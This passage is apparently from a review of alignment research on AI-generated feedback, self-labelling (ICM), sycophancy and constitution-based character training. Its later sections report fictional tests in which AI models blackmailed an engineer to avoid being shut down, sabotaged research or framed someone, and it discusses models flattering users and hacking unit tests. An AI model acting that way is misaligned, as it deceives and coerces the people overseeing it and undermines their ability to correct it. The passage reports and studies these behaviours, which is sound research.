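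Another part of the explanation may be that some models seem to learn more from preferences than others. When the researchers swapped the preference data of two models, Mistral 7B won 68.5% of its comparisons after training on Llama 7B's answers, close to the 71.1% it had reached with its own. Llama 7B barely improved after training on Mistral's answers.

The control does not overturn Google's main result. Lee and colleagues gave AI and human labels the same starting model, so a weak teacher would have held both back. The helpful-dialogue test with direct scores is also hard to explain as copying from a stronger model, since none was involved. A company training the most capable model in existence is in much the same position. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because a strong model, unlike most people, can readily write a detailed, well-informed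 answer, often with less computation than it needs to compare two long ones. Their result does undermine the habit of crediting preference training with gains that better demonstrations would have produced.

### Which labelling errors matter

A judge can disagree with people very often and still train a good model. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a tiny model of 125 million parameters on some of Anthropic's human comparisons and had it label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time. Yet larger models trained on them scored as well as models trained on the human labels, or slightly better. (A reward model and GPT-4 did the scoring, so this is weaker evidence than Google's human ratings.)

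Many of the disagreements were over answers of similar quality. When GPT-4 was asked ten times to choose between two answers, it was much less consistent on these pairs than on the others. In 44% of the disagreements, the scoring model rated the tiny labeller's choice above the human annotator's. In one disagreement, a user had asked which vegetables are healthiest. The annotator chose a reply that only asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while the tiny labeller chose the reply that recommended kale and broccoli.

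Tao and Li also trained a model on only the labels that contradicted people's choices, and its score rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the full set. The gain makes sense because their procedure first teaches a model to imitate the answers labeled as better, and in these pairs the answers people had rejected were nearly as good as the ones they had chosen.

Errors do more damage when they all point the same way. Suppose careful readers prefer A, a short and correct answer, to B, a long and padded one, 80% of the time. A careless annotator shares their taste but records the wrong answer at random in one case out of five. This annotator's labels favour A in

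$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of cases. With 25 such labels there is about a 3% chance that most of them favour B. With 1,000 there is practically none. The reward model will understate A's lead, but it will rank A first.

A judge that adds 2 points to the longer answer can reverse a strong preference. If the judge would otherwise prefer the shorter answer, A, 80% of the time, then A leads by 1.39 points under the Bradley–Terry equation. The length bonus turns that lead into a deficit of 0.61, so the judge prefers A only 35% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn this error. A might still win a majority of 25 labels by luck, but with 1,000 labels the model reliably learns that padding is better.

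Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give the general rule. When a model trains on *N* AI labels alone, the expected squared error in each training step is

$$\text{error} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where *B* is the judge's systematic bias and σ² is the random variation between labels. More labels shrink only the σ² term. In the example, a hundred careful readers would typically put the preference for A within about 4 points of the true 80%, while a million labels from the judge would put it at 35%.

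Liu and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several reward models to keep training from exploiting the quirks of any one. Averaging won't remove a bias toward padding if every reward model learned from the same judge.

Human labels have systematic errors too. In Google's experiment, training on human labels lengthened the summaries almost as much as training on AI labels did. If the raters who compare the final models also like longer answers, a side-by-side test won't reveal the error.

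### Combining human and AI labels

Combining AI and human labels doesn't seem to help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. Combining the labels doesn't remove the AI judge's bias, which dominates if AI labels greatly outnumber human ones.

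Another option is to have people label only the pairs that are hard for the judge. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model first labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels then helps identify the hard pairs, people label them, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports that this method matches the quality of full human labelling while avoiding most of the work.

Routing of this kind has two likely weaknesses. First, some pairs are hard only because the answers are equally good, as with many of the disagreements in Tao and Li's study, and a human label adds little there. Second, pairs affected by a consistent bias may not look hard. If the judge always prefers padded answers, a reward model trained on its labels will reproduce that preference, and those pairs may never reach a person.

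A small random sample of human labels can show whether an AI judge favours longer answers more than people do. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 65% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 similar pairs that people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer answer 66% of the time and people pick it 46% of the time. The judge picks it 20 percentage points more often, so people would probably have picked the longer answer in about 45% of the 10,000 pairs.

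Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the loss that DPO minimises:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large set}} - \left( L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small set}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small set}} \right)$$

The bracketed term measures how much the judge's labels distort training on pairs where the human preference is known. Those pairs often contain answers from a different model, so the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble those in the large set.

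The researchers tested this with judges they had deliberately biased and reliable labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a fixed reference.

| Task and the judge's bias | Labels pooled | Labels corrected | All labels reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, favours the longer answer | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
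| Dialogue, favours text the judge itself would write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between pooled and fully reliable labels. On summaries, it raised the figure from 67.1% to 69.5% even when only 5% of the labels were reliable. These gains are useful but well short of what fully reliable labels would achieve.

The experiment used no new human labels. For summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators by supplying the "reliable" labels, and it also judged the results. The gains were smaller when the judge was a GPT model that had played no part in the training. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pull a model towards any chosen source of labels. If a developer uses a few hundred human labels to correct a hundred thousand AI labels, the people who provided the human labels have a great deal of influence over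 the standard the model learns.

Correction also has a cost when human labels are very scarce, because a bias estimated from 50 labels is itself a noisy figure. Frankel and colleagues show that methods which insist on removing the whole bias can't get below a certain level of noise, however many AI labels they add. They propose removing only a share *a* of it:

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of human labels and *S* is the part of their random variation that the AI labels can't predict. With 50 human labels and an *S* of 0.24, the best share to remove is 89% if the judge's bias is 20 points (*B* = 0.2). If the bias is 2 points, the best share is only 8%, so the developer does better to leave the AI labels almost unchanged.

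In a simulation with 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels, this method did nearly as well as using AI labels alone when the AI judge was accurate, and it relied more on the human labels as the judge's bias grew. But the method has to estimate that bias during training, and the estimate depends on the same 50 human labels.

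## Can a model learn truthfulness from labels it makes itself?

A pretrained model can teach itself to tell true claims from false ones about as well as if it were trained on a small set of correct labels, provided that truth is the most obvious difference between the claims. This would be very useful for questions people can't answer themselves, because the methods for correcting a biased AI judge all need some reliable human labels. Those labels may not exist for a question such as whether a prednisone schedule is safe.

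*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no external labels. ICM assumes that the model already learned a concept of truth in pretraining and that further training only has to bring it out. The model labels a set of claims itself, and a search algorithm looks for the labels that fit together best.

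### Scoring a set of labels

A pretrained model does badly if it labels claims one at a time. On the benchmarks that Wen and colleagues used, its accuracy was often no better than guessing. ICM therefore scores a whole set of labelled claims, *D*, at once:

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

*P*(*D*) is the set's mutual predictability. To calculate it, hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Then do the same for every other label and add up the results:

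$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims})$$

Here *x* is a claim and *y* is its label. If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, it can easily guess each one from the others, and the total is high. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true. Without this penalty, the model could mark every claim true, and each label would be very easy to guess. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

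Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means making them pass without fixing the program. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true either. The probabilities below are invented, with α set to 1 and each contradictory pair counted once.

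| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each hidden label | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 70% | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, True, True, False | 50% | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The sensible labels, in the top row, score highest, with a *P*(*D*) of 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Marking everything true makes the labels more predictable but loses two points for contradictions. The labels True, False, True, False contain no contradictions and follow a single rule, that the worse behaviour is the more harmless one. They score lower than the sensible labels only because the model has learned from people's writing what "harmless" means.

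In practice, Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions tiny by comparison. At that weight, the all-true labels in this example would score higher than the sensible ones (−12.3 versus −21.1). The penalty is therefore not enough to prevent contradictions, and the search has to repair them directly.

### Searching for the best set

Trying every possibility is out of the question, since 2,560 claims allow 2<sup>2560</sup> sets of labels. The search begins with about eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it whichever label the model finds most likely in view of the other labels, repairs any contradictions this causes, and recalculates *U*. If *U* has risen, the change stays. If *U* has changed by a negative amount Δ, the change still stays with probability

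$$e^{\Delta/T}$$

where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. A change that costs 2 points survives 82% of the time at the first step but only about 21% of the time at the thousandth. The early tolerance lets the search escape from a bad start.

Suppose the random start marked claim 1 true, so that lying counts as more harmless than honesty. The search has since marked claim 4 true and now reaches claim 2. Given claim 4, the model marks claim 2 true as well, which contradicts claim 1. The search compares the two ways of resolving the contradiction and keeps the better one, which makes claim 1 false. A correct new label can therefore overturn an earlier mistake. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

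### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels the search found. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and the Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The table gives accuracy on new examples for each source of training labels.

| Task | ICM | Answer key | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
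| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On Alpaca, the "correct" answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from a single annotator. ICM predicted that majority vote better than the single-annotator labels did. This is an achievement, but it was still measured against human opinion.

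Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators got 60% right. A model using its own labels got about 80%, the same as a model given correct labels. So a model's labels can be better than people's, at least when the text contains clues that people overlook.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that surprisingly little of this success needed ICM. Showing the model four examples with random labels raised its accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, presumably because even mislabelled examples show what kind of task it is. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next, closed much of the remaining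 gap on the other tasks.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Some of the success on TruthfulQA may come from a leak, because the rule for contradictions there used information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and all the listed answers have the same correct label. If one of them is plainly wrong, the rule implies that the others are wrong too.

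The parity with correct labels has also been shown only on small training sets. Wen and colleagues used fewer than 3,000 training examples per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many. Using all the correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. The simple self-labelling methods gained less from the extra examples, and in most cases gained nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at that size. I think the parity is good evidence that a model has a usable concept of truth before anyone teaches it one, but weak evidence that correct labels are no longer worth collecting.

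### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pairs were too long for one prompt, so the researchers split them into groups, trained a model on all the groups but one, and had it relabel the remaining group. They trained a reward model on the final labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

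The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were higher quality for mathematics and code.

However, the scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than from human comparisons, so they measure how well each assistant met the standard Anthropic was already using. Human data very probably helped to shape that standard. If the reward model gives high scores to confident falsehoods, both assistants could have received high scores for them.

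RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, also allows a direct test of the reward models. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one that used ICM. On two very hard parts of the test it reached 66%, while most of the others scored close to chance. With only 512 human labels, it did worse than ICM did with 5,000 unlabelled pairs. Self-made labels therefore look most useful where good human labels are scarce, as they often are for truthfulness.

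### Poems about the sun

ICM fails when the correct labels depend on a standard the model has no reason to think of. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one contains the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. With ICM, Llama 70B did no better than guessing.

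Labels that followed the hidden rule would not have contradicted each other. But Llama's judgement of a poem's quality has nothing to do with the sun, so nothing led the search to that rule rather than another. Wen and colleagues say the method can only bring out concepts *salient* to the pretrained model, meaning ones it already represents and readily uses when asked for the judgement in question.

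Llama has a concept of the sun, and labelling would have been trivial if it had been prompted to pick the poem that mentions the sun. But it had no indication that mentioning the sun was the standard, and neither would a more capable model. Truth is different because people have written a great deal about it, and a prompt can name it in one word.

ICM therefore counts as applying a standard. Wen and colleagues suggest combining it with a constitution. People would write each principle, the model would label which answers follow it better, and people would check that the model interpreted the principle as they intended.

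### Where the information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can get more accurate without receiving any new information. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information was in the pretrained model all along. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers *a* as

$$\chi = \sum_i \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Unlike ICM, which predicts each label from all the others, this formula predicts each answer from only the earlier ones, so the sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. The negative of this sum is the number of bits needed to write the set down, so coherent answers are ones with a short description.

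In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. A model that answers each question separately might choose mustard and ketchup, since 35% of people use each. A model that looks for the most coherent pair chooses mayonnaise for both, because 30% of people have that combination and only 17.5% have each of the others.

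The example also shows that more coherent answers can be less accurate. The mayonnaise answers are more likely to both be right, but the expected number of correct answers is only 0.6, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup. Coherence helps most when getting one answer right depends on getting the others right.

Qiu and colleagues treat coherence as a form of regularization, which is a penalty on complicated solutions that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Given *N* correct labels, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

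$$\left|\,\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on labelled ones}\,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 correct labels and δ is 5%. If its answers take 100 bits to describe, its accuracy on all questions could be up to 32 points below its accuracy on the labelled ones. If they take 20 bits, the gap is at most 15 points. The best guarantee of this kind provably comes from measuring description length with the model that best approximates the source of the correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural candidate because it has learned from so much text.

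These results don't quite explain ICM, since they assume that the learner has some correct labels. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that seeking coherence alone can have the same effect. They also note that a method that improves a worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the best one in practice.

Although a conspiracy theory can be very coherent, Qiu and colleagues argue that most contradict what the model learned in pretraining and so score badly. That is a fair answer for fringe beliefs, but it is much less reassuring about mistakes that most writers share, which Shrivastava and colleagues also worry about.

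Too much coherence can also be harmful. Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answer 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to the other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, usually around the twentieth round. Some of the apparent decline after the peak is due to noise, because the highest of 40 noisy results tends to overstate accuracy. In some experiments, the text also became unnatural. The researchers recommend stopping early, but a developer needs some way to measure accuracy to know when to stop.

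### When something stands out more than truth

Standard benchmarks make self-labelling look easier than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets to show this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested bootstrapping, which needs much less compute than ICM and is about as accurate, and several kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They did not test ICM or any fine-tuning.

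The labels a model makes may reflect a feature that is more prominent to it than truth. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The character's opinion was evidently much more prominent to the model than the punctuation.

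The sun experiment left the model to guess the standard, but stating it in the prompt doesn't always solve the problem. For another dataset, made up of political claims from a fact-checking website, the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct. The labels from almost every method still matched the claims' political leaning, which was more salient, better than their correctness. The exception was a method that combined many probes, and it did not help reliably on other datasets.

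Unbalanced data also causes trouble for self-labelling. Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands will usually have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those unlabelled examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, a trivial and unrelated task, scored 0.87 with Llama 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

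Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should give them middling scores. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing mathematics solutions with normative political claims (claims about how things ought to be). They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was as confident about politics as about mathematics. The share was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for the task itself, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

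Those labels would score very well on the measures ICM uses, because they follow a single pattern that the model recognises and don't contradict each other. Nothing in them shows that the model has taken a political position rather than discovered a fact. The same concern applies to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), which uses ICM to bring out a pretrained model's moral judgements. A consistent set of moral labels shows that the model has a moral outlook, but not whether that outlook is good.

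The mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and some methods learned only to tell the two subjects apart. Their broader warning seems right to me. Self-labelling is most valuable where nobody can check the answers, and a failure there could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Do people teach models to flatter?

The character who agreed with a wrong solution showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by giving up a correct answer when a user objects. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Human labels could make this problem worse if the annotators like to be agreed with.

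Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against human labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic. In human comparisons that Anthropic had published, they found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

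More recent work suggests that human raters are less to blame for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three datasets of human preferences, they graded how agreeable each answer was and, separately, whether the user's claim was sound. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

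Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Human labels therefore reward flattery only in some collections and on some subjects, and a developer could collect better labels.

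Even if labels reward agreement only when the user is right, a model may learn to agree instead of learning to check the user's claims. If users are right in 80% of the training conversations, a model that always agrees will be right 80% of the time.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. On three measures, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic after SFT as after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

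That result doesn't rule out human preferences as the original source of the flattery. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training, so the flattery could have started with human raters and reached the small models through generated demonstrations. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the companies don't publish their training data. Either way, replacing human comparisons with AI ones would leave the flattering demonstrations in place.

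An AI judge can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers used instructions like these to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite quality and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause it. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. But the gap grew steadily during training and was still growing at the end.

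### Training a model to hold its ground

Generated data works well against sycophancy when somebody already knows the right answers. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models would agree with a false sum if the user did, even though the models could identify it as wrong. To correct this, they made training data by adding a user's opinion to public language tasks with known answers. For example, a user might say that a glowing film review is negative and ask whether the model agrees. The target answer is the correct one, whatever the user thinks.

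If the added opinions are right only half the time, a model that always agrees with them will be too. It can do better only by ignoring the opinion and looking at the review. A program can produce any number of these examples without anyone judging them. The correct answers come from the original tasks, so the model doesn't have to supply them.

The method can work very well on questions like those in training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a rerun on SmolLM, a small open model, using true-or-false questions. Each question appeared in two versions, and the target was always the correct answer. On 100 test questions, the sycophancy score fell from 0.24 to 0.01.

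*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* describes another remedy, which uses a probe to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracts a penalty from the reward. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. The method can compensate for flawed human labels in the reward model's training data, but only if the developer can first identify how the reward model represents sycophancy.

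### Questions with no known answer

It is harder to say whether such training carries over to matters of opinion, but there is some evidence that it does. Wei and colleagues found that their data significantly reduced sycophancy on prompts they had not used for training, and their tests included political statements with no correct answer.

But resisting pressure about facts and resisting it about opinions are different skills, and Yang and colleagues found that the two moved in opposite directions. The table compares each model after pretraining with the finished version. The "facts" column shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and the "opinions" column shows how often it sided with the user's stated views. The "advice" column averages several measures of excessive validation and tact.

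| Model | Facts | Opinions | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

All three models became harder to talk out of a correct answer and much more likely to echo an opinion. Pretrained models often give garbled replies, so the starting figures are rough, but the pattern is the same in every row. The largest single rise in OLMo 3's opinion score, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows that a developer can't infer how a model handles opinions from how it handles facts. It doesn't show that Wei's training fails, because these models did not receive that training.

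New settings can also bring the behaviour back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so some models' training evidently carries over to new settings much better than others'.

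On questions of opinion, a developer can still train a model to give the same answer to users with opposite views. This needs no answer key because the two replies only have to match, but it doesn't determine what the answer should be. A model would pass this test if it called every liberal claim correct, as the bootstrapped one did, or every conservative claim correct.

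## Can character and values be taught with text a model has written?

A model can learn values from text that another model has written, and can apply them in situations the text doesn't cover. It is much less certain that the values last when later training rewards something else.

Questions of opinion have no answer key, so somebody has to write down how a model should approach them. Anthropic did this for Claude in the constitution it published in January 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is over 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It replaced a list of separate principles with a description of the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for it.

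Anthropic lists four kinds of training data that Claude generates from its constitution: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve the same purpose as the AI preference labels in the 2022 Constitutional AI method. The material about the constitution instead teaches a model what the standard is before anyone trains the model to meet it.

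Joe (2026), who helped write the constitution and was speaking in a personal capacity, thinks it is more important to use the constitution to make and grade training data than to give it to the model as instructions. Joe also argues that strict rules can make a model behave worse, since models already understand moral common sense, and that a model will apply an instruction better in new cases if it knows the reason for it. If models do have this understanding, honesty and kindness are salient concepts to them, and a constitution mostly has to point to these concepts and explain how to weigh them against each other.

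Character training of this kind was common in industry before academics studied it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*, combining a constitution with introspective text written by a model. They found that this method shaped a model's persona more effectively than instructions placed before the conversation.

### Good examples were not enough

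In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked on the problem.

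They think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of it was chat without tools such as email, so in the new setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included many science fiction stories about how an AI behaves when someone tries to shut it down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude.

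The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. An AI judge removed the transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15% on average across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

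They then added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote its answers, and deleted the instructions before training, as OpenAI had done with its safety policy. The most effective instructions were for Claude to oppose deception, be open about its uncertainty, and argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. Training on the resulting answers cut the rate to about 3%.

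In two transcripts that illustrate the difference, both assistants act well, but only the one given the added instructions offers much of an ethical reason. Without the instructions, an assistant that inspects boats refuses to sabotage a rival system but spends most of its answer on the danger the rival poses to vessels. With them, an assistant in another scenario reasons that altering performance data would falsify records, and looks for a proper channel to object to an unfair comparison.

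Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The experiment supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because the added instructions could have improved the answers in other ways. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, which was similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

### Advice to other people

A test stops being good evidence once a model has trained on scenarios that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it.

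Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried data in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers now move faster than the staff, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests letting easily reversed defences run automatically, keeping human approval for the serious ones, and finding ways to make approval faster.

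These training examples involve no blackmail, and Claude has no tools and nothing to gain in them. Training on them still worked as well as training on a much larger set of scenarios that resembled the test.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bad actions removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
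| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. This result matters more, because neither kind of training data was modelled on that assessment.

The pipeline for the advice data has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
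2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Have Claude answer, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

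Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned choices to 2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The instructions in step 5 therefore had very little effect by themselves, although similar instructions had worked well in the test-like scenarios. Perhaps rougher answers were enough in those scenarios because they also showed the right action in the right setting, which advice about a power grid can't do.

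Claude wrote both the problems and the answers, but people had written the constitution, and they also read the drafts and noticed their flaws. In their guidance, the researchers complain, for example, that the imaginary users introduce themselves by name and write long, tidy messages. Claude was still applying a standard that people had supplied, though it had a good deal of room to interpret it.

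### When the generator shares the fault

The researchers also filtered the test-like transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic was already using for RLHF, but this worked even less well than using a judge that only removed bad actions. They believe the reward model shared Claude's poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in this setting. A developer who trusted its scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

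The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data because Claude Opus 4, though more capable, was more prone to blackmail and similar misbehaviour. They could make that choice because they already had a test for this misbehaviour. If nobody has thought to test for a fault, a developer would probably pick the most capable model and might copy its fault into the next one, possibly even through data that looks clean.

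A dataset can also teach a bad habit even when every example is good. Google DeepMind had this problem in 2026 while training Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. To teach the model to use its initiative appropriately, the researchers generated conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. The finished model asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" In response, the researchers had a model scan batches of transcripts for recurring patterns and then count how often each occurred in the whole dataset.

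They also found a recurring plot in their generated documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. They suspected that the model learned a muddled lesson from this, and added the plot to a list of patterns for the generator to avoid.

### Documents and stories

The advice data has the form of a chat. Synthetic document training instead uses articles and stories like those a model reads in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one version of the documents and badly in another.

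The models then answered questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model with no added documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and those about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering it to 31%.

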